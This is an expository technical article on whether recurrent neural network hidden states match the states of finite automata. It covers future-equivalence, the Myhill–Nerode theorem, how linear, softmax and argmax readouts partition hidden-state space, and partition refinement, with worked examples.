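# Do a recurrent network's hidden states correspond to the states of a finite automaton?

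## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what makes two states the same

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is always one of a fixed, finite set. McCulloch and Pitts wrote about "nerve nets with circles" in 1943, and Kleene recast them as finite automata in 1956, according to the course chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues began to extract automata from trained networks by clustering their hidden states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) continues this line of work. All such work assumes that the vectors inside a trained network correspond in some way to the states of an automaton. Whether they do depends on the criterion for counting two vectors as the same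 state.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes from its internals. They want to know whether hidden states correspond to the states of an automaton because a person can read a small automaton and a computer can check it. Test scores are a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted automata from networks with perfect training and test accuracy on simple languages, and found that some of those networks had not learned the intended language.

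### The network as a state machine

Fix a finite alphabet of input symbols. A recurrent network consists of a starting hidden state h₀, an update function f and a readout g. On reading the symbol a in hidden state h, the network moves to a new hidden state h' and produces an output y from whatever hidden state it is in:

h' = f(h, a),  y = g(h).

In the simplest kind, the Elman network, f(h, a) = σ(Vh + Wx + b), where x is a vector that encodes the symbol a (1 in that symbol's position, 0 elsewhere), V and W are matrices, b is a bias vector, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The readout usually applies one more matrix and bias, sometimes followed by a step that turns the result into probabilities or a single class. Other architectures have a more complicated f, but the next state is still f(h, a) as long as h includes everything the network carries from one symbol to the next. For a network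 with several recurrent layers, Weiss and colleagues therefore join the layers' vectors into one.

We extend f to whole strings, so that f(h, w) is the hidden state the network reaches from h after reading the string w, and f(h, ε) = h for the empty string ε. The network's output on w is then g(f(h₀, w)).

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set Q of states, an input alphabet, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state δ(q, a) for every state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It accepts a string if it is in a state in F after reading the string from q₀, and rejects it otherwise. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and a language is regular if it is the language of some DFA. A Moore machine, which Edward F. Moore introduced in 1956, has an output symbol for each state instead of the set F. A DFA is thus a Moore machine with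 only two outputs, accept and reject. Some authors use "DFA" for both.

The network's f corresponds to the automaton's δ, g to the output labels and h₀ to q₀. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) makes this correspondence exact by defining a "sequential machine" as a state set, a start state, a transition function and an output function, with no limit on the size of the state set. A sequential machine with finitely many states and outputs 0 and 1 is a DFA, and one whose states are vectors of real numbers can be a recurrent network. A recurrent network is therefore already what Weiss and colleagues call a "deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine".

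Even a small recurrent network can have infinitely many hidden states. The language MAJORITY, for example, consists of the strings of 0s and 1s with strictly more 1s than 0s. A network can recognise it with two hidden units, one that counts the 1s and one that counts the 0s, and a readout that accepts when the first count exceeds the second. Longer inputs give larger counts, so the network keeps reaching new hidden states. This makes it harder to check what a network accepts. To find out whether a DFA accepts any string, one can search its finitely many states for an accepting state that some input leads to. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm answers the same question for all recurrent networks, even quite simple ones.

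Numbers on a real computer have finitely many bits, so *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) treats a trained recurrent controller as a finite-state machine from the start. But a network of 100 units with 32 bits each has 2 to the power 3,200 possible hidden states, far too many for anyone to read. The aim of extraction is therefore a compact description.

Most of those vectors never occur. A hidden state is reachable if it equals f(h₀, w) for some finite string w, meaning that the network enters it after reading w from its initial state h₀. A two-symbol alphabet has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of length n or less, so the network can reach at most that many hidden states within n steps. Even with no limit on length, the reachable states form only a countable subset of a continuous space.

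### Parity, where output and state coincide

Parity is the usual first example. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A Moore machine does this with two states, "even" and "odd", where a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. Recurrent networks can learn this task too. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained one on short sequences only, and its error also went to zero on much longer ones, in tests up to length 10,000.

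A small network built by hand shows what the correspondence looks like from inside. The new parity is the exclusive-or of the old parity and the current symbol, and a single layer of an Elman network cannot compute exclusive-or. The remedy in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, which works for any DFA, is to leave the last linear step of each update to the following update and to the readout. For parity, two units r and s suffice. Let ReLU(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, start from (0, 0), and set

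r' = ReLU(r − 2s + a),  s' = ReLU(r − 2s + a − 1),  y = r − 2s.

However long the input, this network only ever enters three hidden states:

| Hidden state (r, s) | Output | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first and third rows differ only in the name of the hidden state. The vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1) give the same output and lead to the same next state on either symbol, so they produce the same outputs on every input. They are redundant, and merging them leaves the two-state parity automaton.

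The same network shows why reachability matters. If we set its hidden state by hand to (0.3, 0), its output alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 with each further 1. Every other starting value between 0 and ½ gives a different pair of outputs. If exact outputs count, the plane of hidden states therefore contains infinitely many different behaviours, but only two of them occur in use.

Parity is too easy in one respect, because its two automaton states have different outputs. Sorting the reachable hidden states by output alone would therefore recover the automaton. This does not work for many other tasks.

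### Same output now, same output always

Cristopher Moore (2019), in *Automata, languages, and grammars*, uses the language of strings of a's and b's that never have two b's in a row. His DFA for it has three states:

- State 1: no bb so far, and the last symbol was not b (the start state). Accept.
- State 2: no bb so far, and the last symbol was b. Accept.
- State 3: bb has occurred. Reject, whatever follows.

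A network that recognises this language perfectly accepts both the string a and the string b. If a b is then added to each, the first string becomes ab, which the network still accepts, and the second becomes bb, which it rejects. The hidden states after a and after b therefore give the same output but lead to different outputs when the same symbol follows.

Two relations between hidden states need separate names. Hidden states h₁ and h₂ are output-equivalent if

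g(h₁) = g(h₂),

and future-equivalent if

g(f(h₁, w)) = g(f(h₂, w)) for every finite string w.

Whether two outputs count as equal depends on the readout, which may or may not treat slightly different pairs of numbers as the same answer. In either case, future-equivalent states are also output-equivalent, because w may be the empty string. The converse is false, as the example with a and b shows.

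Each relation divides the hidden states into groups that do not overlap, and every future-equivalence group lies inside a single output group. Only the future-equivalence groups behave like the states of an automaton, because only for them do the current group and the symbol read always determine the next group. To see why they do, suppose h₁ and h₂ are future-equivalent and both read the symbol a. Reading any string w after that is the same as reading aw from h₁ and h₂, so their outputs agree. Therefore f(h₁, a) and f(h₂, a) are also future-equivalent. Output groups do not always have this property. In the example, some hidden states in the accepting group stay in it on reading b and others leave it, so an automaton with one state per output would have no well-defined transition from its accepting state on b.

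The two relations also require different evidence. Checking whether two hidden states have the same output takes one evaluation of the readout for each. A single string that leads them to different outputs proves that they are not future-equivalent, but proving that they are requires ruling out such a difference for infinitely many strings. If the machine has finitely many states, one can determine in finitely many steps which states are future-equivalent by repeatedly splitting the groups of states with the same output.

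### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that the idea of "same future" is enough to build the smallest possible automaton for a language. Their theorem concerns strings, with no mention of any machine's internals. For a language L, call two strings u and v equivalent, written u ≡ v, if no continuation separates them:

u ≡ v exactly when, for every string w, uw is in L if and only if vw is in L.

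[u] denotes the class of all strings equivalent to u. By the theorem, a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many of these classes. In that case, its smallest DFA has one state per class, and this DFA, called the minimal automaton, is unique up to renaming of its states.

Cristopher Moore's proof starts by showing that no DFA for L can have fewer states than L has classes. Suppose two strings u and v lead some DFA for L to the same state. Any further string w then leads to the same state after both u and v, so the DFA either accepts both uw and vw or rejects both, which means u ≡ v. Strings from different classes must therefore lead to different states.

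One state per class is also enough. The machine starts in [ε], moves from [u] to [ua] on reading a, and accepts in [u] when u is in L. The move does not depend on the choice of u within its class, since u ≡ v implies ua ≡ va by the argument already given for hidden states. After reading w the machine is in [w], so it accepts exactly the strings of L. The states of any other DFA for L of the same size must correspond one-to-one with the classes, with matching transitions, so it is the same machine with its states renamed. A larger DFA can only divide the classes further, keeping apart strings that it could safely merge.

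The language without bb has three classes: strings with no bb that do not end in b, strings with no bb that end in b, and strings with bb. MAJORITY has infinitely many. If i is smaller than j, appending i 0s to a string of i 1s gives a tie, while appending i 0s to a string of j 1s leaves a majority of 1s. Strings of 1s of different lengths are therefore in different classes, so no DFA recognises the language. The theorem also holds for Moore machines, with the same proof, if "uw is in L if and only if vw is in L" is replaced by "the output after uw equals the output after vw".

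### Which partition matches the minimal automaton?

The theorem also applies to networks. If L is the language that a network accepts, then u ≡ v holds exactly when the hidden states f(h₀, u) and f(h₀, v) are future-equivalent. The future-equivalence groups of reachable hidden states therefore correspond one-to-one with the Myhill–Nerode classes. If there are finitely many classes, the groups also match the states of the minimal automaton one-to-one.

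A division of the hidden-state space into regions matches the minimal automaton if any two reachable hidden states lie in the same region exactly when they are future-equivalent. Where it places unreachable vectors doesn't matter. Grouping hidden states by output never splits an automaton state, but it can merge several into one region. Treating every distinct reachable vector as its own state avoids such merging but can split one automaton state into many, as with (0, 0) and (2, 1) in the parity network. The right division lies between these two or coincides with one of them. Van Rossem and Saxe start their extraction with one state for every distinct hidden vector and then merge states. An extraction that starts from the readout's regions has to split them instead.

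Matching an automaton's behaviour does not determine how a network's hidden states are arranged. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) defines success purely by behaviour: a model that generates sequences has recovered a DFA if it gives positive probability to exactly the sequences that the DFA allows. A network could pass such a test with two hidden vectors per automaton state or with two million. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, therefore examine the hidden states directly and ask whether a simple decoding function maps them to the states of the minimal DFA. Simplicity matters because the theorem already guarantees that some function from reachable hidden states to the automaton's states exists if the network classifies every string of a regular language correctly. The theorem does not limit how complicated that function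 may be.

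## Choosing which outputs count as identical: linear, softmax and argmax readouts

Whether two hidden states are output-equivalent depends on what the readout reports. Most recurrent classifiers first compute one real number for each output class. These numbers, the logits, are

z = Wh + b,

where h is a hidden state of n units, W is a matrix with k rows and n columns, and b is a bias vector with k entries. Row i of W, written wᵢ, is the readout vector of class i, so the logit of class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ. A network may output the logits themselves, turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, or name only the class with the largest logit, the argmax. Equal logits always give equal probabilities, and equal probabilities always give the same argmax. Going from logits to softmax to argmax can therefore merge groups of hidden states but never split them.

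### Equal logits

Let h and h' be any two hidden states (the prime now marks a second state, not the next one). The bias cancels when we subtract their logits:

z − z' = W(h − h').

Two hidden states h and h' have the same logits exactly when h − h' lies in the kernel of W, the set of vectors that W sends to zero. The kernel is a subspace of dimension n minus the rank of W (its number of linearly independent rows). Adding h to every vector in the kernel gives all the hidden states with the same logits as h. These groups of hidden states are parallel flat slices that together fill the space.

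With 100 hidden units and two output classes, W has rank at most 2, so each slice has at least 98 dimensions. If there are at least as many classes as units, W can have rank n. When it does, its kernel contains only the zero vector, so every hidden state is its own group.

In the hand-built parity network, W is the single row (1, −2), and its kernel is the set of multiples of (2, 1), so the redundant states (0, 0) and (2, 1) lie on the same slice. Any two hidden states on the same slice are future-equivalent, because the update depends on the hidden state only through r − 2s, the same combination that the readout uses. Few networks have this property. An LSTM, a common recurrent architecture, carries a second vector called the cell state, which affects later updates but does not enter the readout. Two LSTM states that differ only in the cell state have the same logits, but their logits may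 differ after the next symbol.

In a trained network, the kernel depends partly on the chosen tolerance. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) call the kernel of a stack of linear probes the "probe-invisible subspace". They find it with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions and gives the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. They treat directions with a factor below a chosen threshold as invisible. The same method works for W, but the dimension of the slices then depends on the threshold.

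### Equal softmax probabilities

Softmax gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Dividing one probability by another removes the shared denominator and leaves pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). The probabilities therefore fix the differences between logits, and those differences fix the probabilities. Two hidden states have the same probabilities exactly when their logits differ by one number c in every entry:

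W(h − h') = c**1**,

where **1** is the vector of k ones. The case c = 0 is the kernel again. Any other solution requires a vector d with Wd = **1**, which exists exactly when **1** lies in the column space of W, the set of all vectors that W can produce. If it does, each slice gains one dimension, in the direction d. If it does not, softmax merges nothing that equal logits had kept apart.

There is a way to picture this condition. Wd = **1** means that wᵢ·d = 1 for every class i, so the extra dimension exists exactly when all the readout vectors lie on one hyperplane that misses the origin. (A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it: a line in a plane, a plane in ordinary space.)

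The column space usually contains **1** when there are few classes. If k is at most n and the readout vectors are linearly independent, the column space is the whole k-dimensional space, which includes **1**. The slices then have n − k + 1 dimensions, so with 100 units and two classes they have 99 dimensions instead of 98.

When there are more classes than units, the column space is only part of the k-dimensional space and usually does not contain **1**. For example, with two hidden units, r and s, and three classes with readout vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the logits are (r, s, 0). Because the third logit is always 0, no change of hidden state can raise all three by the same amount, so different hidden states give different probabilities. If the third readout vector is (½, ½) instead, all three vectors lie on a line that does not pass through the origin. Adding (1, 1) to the hidden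 state then raises every logit by 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A recogniser for a regular language belongs to the few-class case because it has only two outputs, accept and reject. Machine translation models belong to the many-class case, with typical sizes of about 30,000 output classes and 1,024 units according to *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022).

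Training also affects whether **1** lies in the column space. Adding a constant to every entry of one column of W shifts all logits equally, so it changes neither the softmax output nor the training loss. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that the entries of the loss gradient for each column therefore sum to zero. Each column's sum then stays at its initial value under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that for a softmax classification layer these column sums are the only independent quantities that gradient flow conserves.

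Many training runs also use weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. With weight decay of strength λ, the column sums shrink in proportion to exp(−λt), where t is training time. Kunin and colleagues measured these sums in the final layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, over 100 passes through its training data, and found that they followed the predicted curves almost exactly. VGG-16 is not recurrent, but the argument involves only the last layer, so it should carry over to any network that uses W only as its last layer. The argument does depend on the training algorithm, because the widely used Adam algorithm rescales each weight's gradient separately, and the rescaled entries of a column need not sum to zero.

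Suppose every column sum of W has reached zero. The entries of Wd then sum to zero for every d, while the entries of **1** sum to k. So **1** lies outside the column space and softmax adds no dimension, even with 100 units and two classes. The direction that used to raise all logits together now changes none of them, so the equal-logit groups have grown to match the softmax groups, which are no smaller than before.

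There is a reason to distrust equal logits as a criterion for a network trained through softmax. Grouping hidden states by equal softmax outputs depends only on the differences between readout vectors, which affect the loss. Grouping them by equal logits also depends on the column sums of the readout matrix, which have no effect on the loss. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities on every input but differ in which hidden states have equal logits, merely because one was trained with weight decay. Equal logits make more sense when the logits are themselves the trained output, as in a network that predicts real numbers.

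### Equal argmax

Class i has the largest logit when

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ > 0 for every other class j.

Each inequality places h on one side of a hyperplane, so the decision region of class i is an intersection of k − 1 half-spaces. This region is a convex polyhedron, so it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The logits of classes i and j tie on the hyperplane (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0, where a fixed rule, such as taking the lower-numbered class, decides the output. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves that taking the argmax after softmax gives the same regions, because the exponential function is increasing and all classes share one denominator.

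Without a bias, multiplying h by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number, so their order doesn't change. Each region is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains a hidden state, it also contains every positive multiple of that state.

A recogniser often has just one output and accepts when w·h + b > 0. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron. The accepting region is a half-space, the same one that a two-class argmax readout would give with w = w₁ − w₂ and b = b₁ − b₂. The parity network becomes such a recogniser if it accepts when r − 2s > ½, which is true of the state (1, 0) but not of (0, 0) or (2, 1). Passing the output through a sigmoid, an increasing function that yields a probability, does not change which hidden states have equal outputs. Requiring a probability of 0.9 instead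 of 0.5 moves the boundary to a parallel hyperplane.

Some classes may have no region. Suppose there is no bias and wᵢ is a weighted average of other readout vectors. The logit of class i is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Grivas and colleagues call such classes "unargmaxable". In models with biases, they test a class by using linear programming to search for a point that satisfies all of the class's inequalities. They checked 7 language models and 143 translation models and found unargmaxable classes, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary items, in 13 of the translation models. This can happen only when there are many classes in few dimensions. If the readout vectors are linearly independent, none of them is an average of the others and every class has a region.

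### A two-unit example

Let W be the 2 by 2 identity matrix and b = 0, so the logits of a hidden state (r, s) are r and s.

| Hidden state and logits (r, s) | r − s | Softmax | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.69, 0.31 | class 1 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0.8 | 0.69, 0.31 | class 1 |
| (0.9, −0.6) | 1.5 | 0.82, 0.18 | class 1 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 | 0.31, 0.69 | class 2 |

The kernel of the identity matrix contains only the zero vector, so each equal-logit group is a single point and the four states are in different groups. The first two states differ by (0.4, 0.4), a multiple of (1, 1), so softmax gives them the same probabilities. The softmax groups are the diagonal lines on which r − s is constant. The argmax groups are the half-planes on either side of the line r = s, and each contains infinitely many of these diagonals.

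Adding a third hidden unit that the readout does not use extends every group along the new axis, so the points become lines, the lines become planes and the half-planes become half-spaces.

### Temperature, bias and a bounded state space

Some networks divide the logits by a positive temperature T before softmax. This replaces W and b with W/T and b/T, which does not change the kernel, whether **1** is in the column space, or the order of the logits. All three partitions therefore stay the same, although the probabilities change. At T = 0.1, the first state in the table gives class 1 a probability of 0.9997 and the third gives it more than 0.999999, so both round to 1.000 at three decimals. A method that treats nearly equal probabilities as equal can therefore merge softmax groups at low temperatures, even though they remain distinct in exact arithmetic.

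Adding a bias leaves the equal-logit and softmax groups unchanged, since it cancels in z − z', but moves the boundaries between argmax regions. With b = (0, 1) in the example, the boundary becomes r − s = 1, so the first two states belong to class 2 and the third remains in class 1. No bias can separate the first two, because they lie on the same softmax line.

Biases can also create bounded regions. Suppose a network has one hidden unit r and three classes with logits r, −r and β. If β = 0, class 3 never has the largest logit on its own, because its readout vector, 0, is the average of the other two, 1 and −1. If β = 0.5, class 3 has the largest logit whenever r is between −0.5 and 0.5.

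The range of the hidden units also matters. Tanh units only take values between −1 and 1. With β = 1.5, class 3 has the largest logit throughout that range, and the regions of the other two classes, which begin at 1.5 and −1.5, contain no possible hidden state. Grivas and colleagues point out that a region can lie entirely outside the range only if the readout has a bias. Without one, every region that exists is a cone that reaches arbitrarily close to the origin, so any range of values around the origin includes part of it. Even then, the network may never enter that part, because the states it reaches depend on its update function.

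### What trained networks do with this geometry

The hidden states of text classifiers are arranged in a way that reflects the softmax shift. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, trained three recurrent architectures on real and artificial texts. The artificial language had one "evidence" word for each class and one neutral word, and each text was labelled with the class that had the most evidence words. With three classes, more than 97% of the variance of the hidden states lay in two dimensions. The states filled an equilateral triangle in these dimensions, and the readout vectors pointed at its corners. Each evidence word moved the hidden state towards the corner of its class, while the neutral word barely moved it.

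The same pattern held for up to ten classes. The hidden states for N classes filled a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, in N − 1 dimensions. When networks sorted real news articles into three or four topics, their hidden states formed a less regular triangle or tetrahedron. Aitken and colleagues' explanation is that softmax cancels the total amount of evidence, so a network needs to remember only N − 1 relative scores. The simplex also fits the analysis of column sums, because the vectors from the centre of a regular simplex to its corners add up to zero. A readout matrix with these vectors as rows therefore has column sums of zero.

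Two variations of the task support this explanation. In the first, the labels were not exclusive, so a text could express admiration, approval, both or neither. The network had to make two independent decisions, and the total evidence mattered. Its hidden states filled a square, whereas two exclusive classes would have needed only a line. In the second, the labels were star ratings from one to five. Because these classes have an order, the hidden states formed a plane instead of the four-dimensional simplex that five unrelated classes would give. The dimension therefore depends on more than the number of classes, and Aitken and colleagues found that the strength of regularisation changes it too.

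These classifiers also show that hidden states in the same argmax region can respond differently to later words. In the three-class network, one text may have one more "sports" word than it has words for any other topic, and another may have ten more. Both hidden states are in the sports region, but two more words about finance would change the label of the first text and not of the second. The network keeps a running count, like the network for MAJORITY, and the decision region shows only which count is highest.

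Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023) studied the regions, which they call "readout zones", in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*. Their networks processed an image over ten time steps and sorted it into one of 100 classes, using a readout of 512 units with no bias. To picture the zones, they simulated four random classes in two dimensions. Without a bias, the zones were triangles with a corner at the origin; in higher dimensions they are cones. Adding a bias shifted the zones, but they still looked like triangles at distances from the origin much larger than the bias.

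Their trained networks operated at such distances. In a version trained with a bias, the bias vector had length 0.27, while the hidden vectors had lengths between 5.1 and 17.9. Removing that bias after training left the best accuracy at 53%. For these networks, the cone is a good approximation even with a bias.

Within a cone, the distance from h to the boundary between classes i and j is (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ, so halving h halves its distance to every boundary. Thorat and colleagues looked at images that the network eventually classified correctly and found that their hidden vectors were shorter and less aligned with the zone's readout vector while still in a wrong zone. Correctly and incorrectly classified images moved about equally far at each step, but the incorrectly classified ones started nearer to a boundary and could cross it more easily. The argmax is the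 same throughout a zone, so it doesn't show how close a hidden vector is to a boundary.

Hidden states often form clusters inside the regions. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, provide evidence for and against treating a cluster and its region as the same thing. They trained networks to recognise what a user wants from a short request. On SNIPS, a dataset with seven equally common intents, the final hidden states formed seven compact clusters. The average cosine similarity between a cluster's centre and its readout vector was 0.93 to 0.96 across the configurations they report, where 1 means the same direction. Cluster and region nearly coincide here, at least for hidden states at the ends of sentences.

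The hidden states of these networks often needed fewer than the N − 1 = 6 dimensions that the simplex pattern predicts. For networks with 20 hidden units, four or five dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance. This is consistent with the geometry of argmax, which requires only that no readout vector be an average of others. For example, seven readout vectors spaced evenly around a circle give seven wedge-shaped regions in two dimensions.

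On ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which about 74% of the requests have the same intent, the clusters of hidden states did not always match the readout's regions. The hidden states for requests about aircraft types did not form a separate cluster, since on average they were closer to another intent's states than to each other. The network still classified these requests fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.71 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Requests for flight numbers did form a fairly distinct cluster, but scored only 0.40. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues attribute the difference to the readout vectors, which pointed close to the centre of the aircraft states (cosine 0.91) but much further from that of the flight-number states (0.57).

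The test set contained only nine aircraft requests and eight flight-number requests, so the scores are rough. The cosine with one readout vector also does not determine the argmax, which depends on how that class's logit compares with all the others. But such cases are unsurprising, because a region is defined by inequalities between logits, and these do not require its states to be close together or far from states in neighbouring regions.

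### What the readout leaves undetermined

Distances between hidden states have a further weakness as evidence: the outputs do not fix them. Suppose two networks compute the same logits on every input through readouts without bias, that each readout matrix has rank n, and that the first network's hidden states span the whole n-dimensional space. Lee and Kondor prove that exactly one invertible matrix A then connects the two networks:

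h* = A⁻ᵀh,  W* = WAᵀ,

where the star marks the second network, Aᵀ is the transpose of A and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of that transpose. The two changes cancel in W*h*, which is why the logits stay the same. If the readouts have biases, the hidden states may also differ by a constant shift, which the biases absorb. If only the softmax probabilities agree, and the readout vectors do not all lie on one hyperplane, the second matrix becomes W* = WAᵀ + **1**cᵀ for some vector c. The extra term adds the same vector to every readout vector, and so the same number to every logit. In a numerical check with 32 units and 10 classes, Lee and Kondor applied 100 random changes of this kind to 1,000 hidden states. No probability changed by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

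In the two-unit example, this freedom can change which states are closest to each other. The state (0.9, 0.1) is 0.57 away from (0.5, −0.3) and 0.70 away from (0.9, −0.6), so (0.5, −0.3) is nearer. Multiplying the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing the first column of W by 10 leaves every output the same, but the distances become 4.02 and 0.70, so the state that was (0.9, −0.6) is now nearer. A clustering method that uses ordinary distance could therefore group the states differently in the two versions. The decision regions still match, since a hidden state lies in the region of class i in one version if and only if the transformed state lies in that class's region in the other.

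The theorem requires a matrix of rank n, which must have at least n rows, so it does not apply directly to some networks that imitate automata, such as a recogniser with two outputs and 100 units. In such a network, the logits do not determine where a hidden state lies within its slice, and two networks with equal logits can differ there in ways that no matrix A describes. Lee and Kondor's more general result covers this case by treating each slice as a single point and comparing only what remains.

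A network with transformed hidden states also needs a transformed update to keep the same behaviour over time. The new update undoes the change of coordinates, applies f and then redoes the change. An Elman network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so most changes of coordinates would turn its update into one that no Elman network of the same size can compute. The architecture may therefore favour some coordinates over others, even though the readout does not.

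### At most k regions

A readout with k output classes divides the hidden-state space into at most k argmax regions. There are fewer if some class is unargmaxable, and some regions contain no reachable states if the network never produces the corresponding outputs. Each region is convex and therefore connected, so a class cannot have separate pieces that might stand for different automaton states. When a network makes several yes-or-no decisions at once, as in the task with admiration and approval, each combination of answers counts as one class, so two decisions give up to four regions.

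The number of automaton states has no such limit. For example, the minimal automaton for the language of all strings whose length is a multiple of 100 has 100 states, one for each remainder, and only one of them accepts. A single thresholded output divides the hidden space of a network that recognises this language into two regions. The hidden states for the 99 nonzero remainders all lie in the rejecting half-space, regardless of the architecture or how well training went.

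Using softmax probabilities instead removes the limit on the number of groups but doesn't solve the problem. A continuous space of hidden states can have infinitely many softmax groups, and a slight difference in confidence puts two hidden states in different groups even if they always lead to the same decisions. The task also doesn't require the network to give the 99 rejecting remainders different probabilities, because the correct answer is the same for all of them. They differ only in how many more symbols must follow before the network should accept.

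## Splitting output regions by future behaviour

Reading further symbols can separate hidden states that share a decision region, such as those for the 99 nonzero remainders. Partition refinement does this by starting from the decision regions and splitting any region whose members move to different regions after the same symbol. It repeats this on the resulting groups until a round splits nothing. Edward F. Moore used the procedure in 1956 to minimise finite automata. It works the same way on hidden states, except that there may be infinitely many of them.

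### The refinement procedure

Let P₀ be the partition of the hidden states into decision regions. Two hidden states h and h' share a group of the next partition, Pᵢ₊₁, exactly when

- they share a group of Pᵢ, and
- for every symbol a, f(h, a) and f(h', a) share a group of Pᵢ.

By induction, h and h' share a group of Pᵢ exactly when the network classifies them the same way now and after reading any string of at most i more symbols. The induction step holds because a string of i + 1 symbols is one symbol followed by i others. For the language of strings that don't contain bb, the hidden states after a and after b share the accepting region in P₀, but P₁ separates them because reading b next takes them to different regions.

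If a round splits nothing, no later round can split anything, since each partition depends only on the one before it. The groups are then the future-equivalence groups, which can serve as the states of an automaton.

Suppose the hidden states form m future-equivalence groups and have k different outputs. Then at most m − k rounds can split a group, because P₀ has k groups, each round that splits one adds at least one more, and no partition has more than m. The language of strings whose length is a multiple of 100 has m = 100 and k = 2, and it needs all 98 rounds. The first round separates the states with remainder 99, which are one symbol away from acceptance, the next separates those with remainder 98, and so on.

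The preimage of a region R under a string w is the set of hidden states from which reading w leads into R. Geometrically, each group in Pᵢ is an intersection of such preimages, with one decision region chosen for each string of length i or less. With two symbols there are 15 strings of length 3 or less, so a network with two output classes could have up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 groups in P₃, although many of the intersections may be empty.

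### An example: counting 1s in threes

Consider the language of strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. A network with three hidden units can recognise it. Write the hidden state as (p, q, r), start from (1, 0, 0), and let

reading 0: (p, q, r) → (p, q, r),
reading 1: (p, q, r) → (r, p, q),
accept when p > ½.

This network only ever enters the three unit vectors, one for each remainder:

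| Hidden state | Number of 1s, modulo 3 | Output now | Output after a further 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | accept | reject |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | reject | reject |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | reject | accept |

P₀ puts the last two states in one group. Reading a 1 sends (0, 1, 0) to a rejecting state and (0, 0, 1) to the accepting state, so the first round splits them. Each reachable state now has its own group, and refinement stops with the three states of the minimal automaton.

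Refining the whole space takes longer. A further 1 moves r into first place, so P₁ has four cells, determined by whether p and r are above ½. Their transitions are not yet well defined. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) share a cell, but reading a 1 turns them into (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), which lie in different cells. The second round therefore adds the condition q > ½, which determines the output after 11. This gives eight cells, one for each combination of coordinates above and below ½. A third 1 brings p back to first place and adds no new condition, so refinement stops.

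The network reaches three of these eight cells and enters the other five only if someone sets the hidden state by hand. From (0, 0, 0) it rejects every continuation, and from (1, 1, 1) it accepts every continuation. The three cells with exactly two coordinates above ½ form a separate cycle. From (1, 1, 0), for instance, the network accepts unless the number of further 1s leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The eight-state machine thus contains automata for several languages, and the start state determines which one the network runs.

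### Groups can be curved or in several pieces

Decision regions are convex. In the example, all later groups are also convex because the updates are linear. The preimage of a half-space under a linear map is a half-space, the whole space or empty, and an intersection of convex sets is convex.

ReLU updates break this pattern. Take a network with two units, r and s, that accepts when r + s > ½, and suppose that one of its symbols, a, has the update

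r' = ReLU(r − 2),  s' = ReLU(1 − r).

The network accepts at (0, 1) and (3, 0), and it also accepts after reading a from either state. The state halfway between them, (1.5, 0.5), accepts now, but reading a moves the network to (0, 0), which rejects. The network accepts after a exactly when r is below ½ or above 2.5, so the states that accept both now and after a form two separate pieces.

Tanh updates can do the same. If the symbol updates the state by r' = tanh(10r − 5) and s' = tanh(−10r − 5), and the network accepts when r + s > −1, then it accepts after the symbol if r was above about 0.5 or below about −0.5, and rejects if r was between those values.

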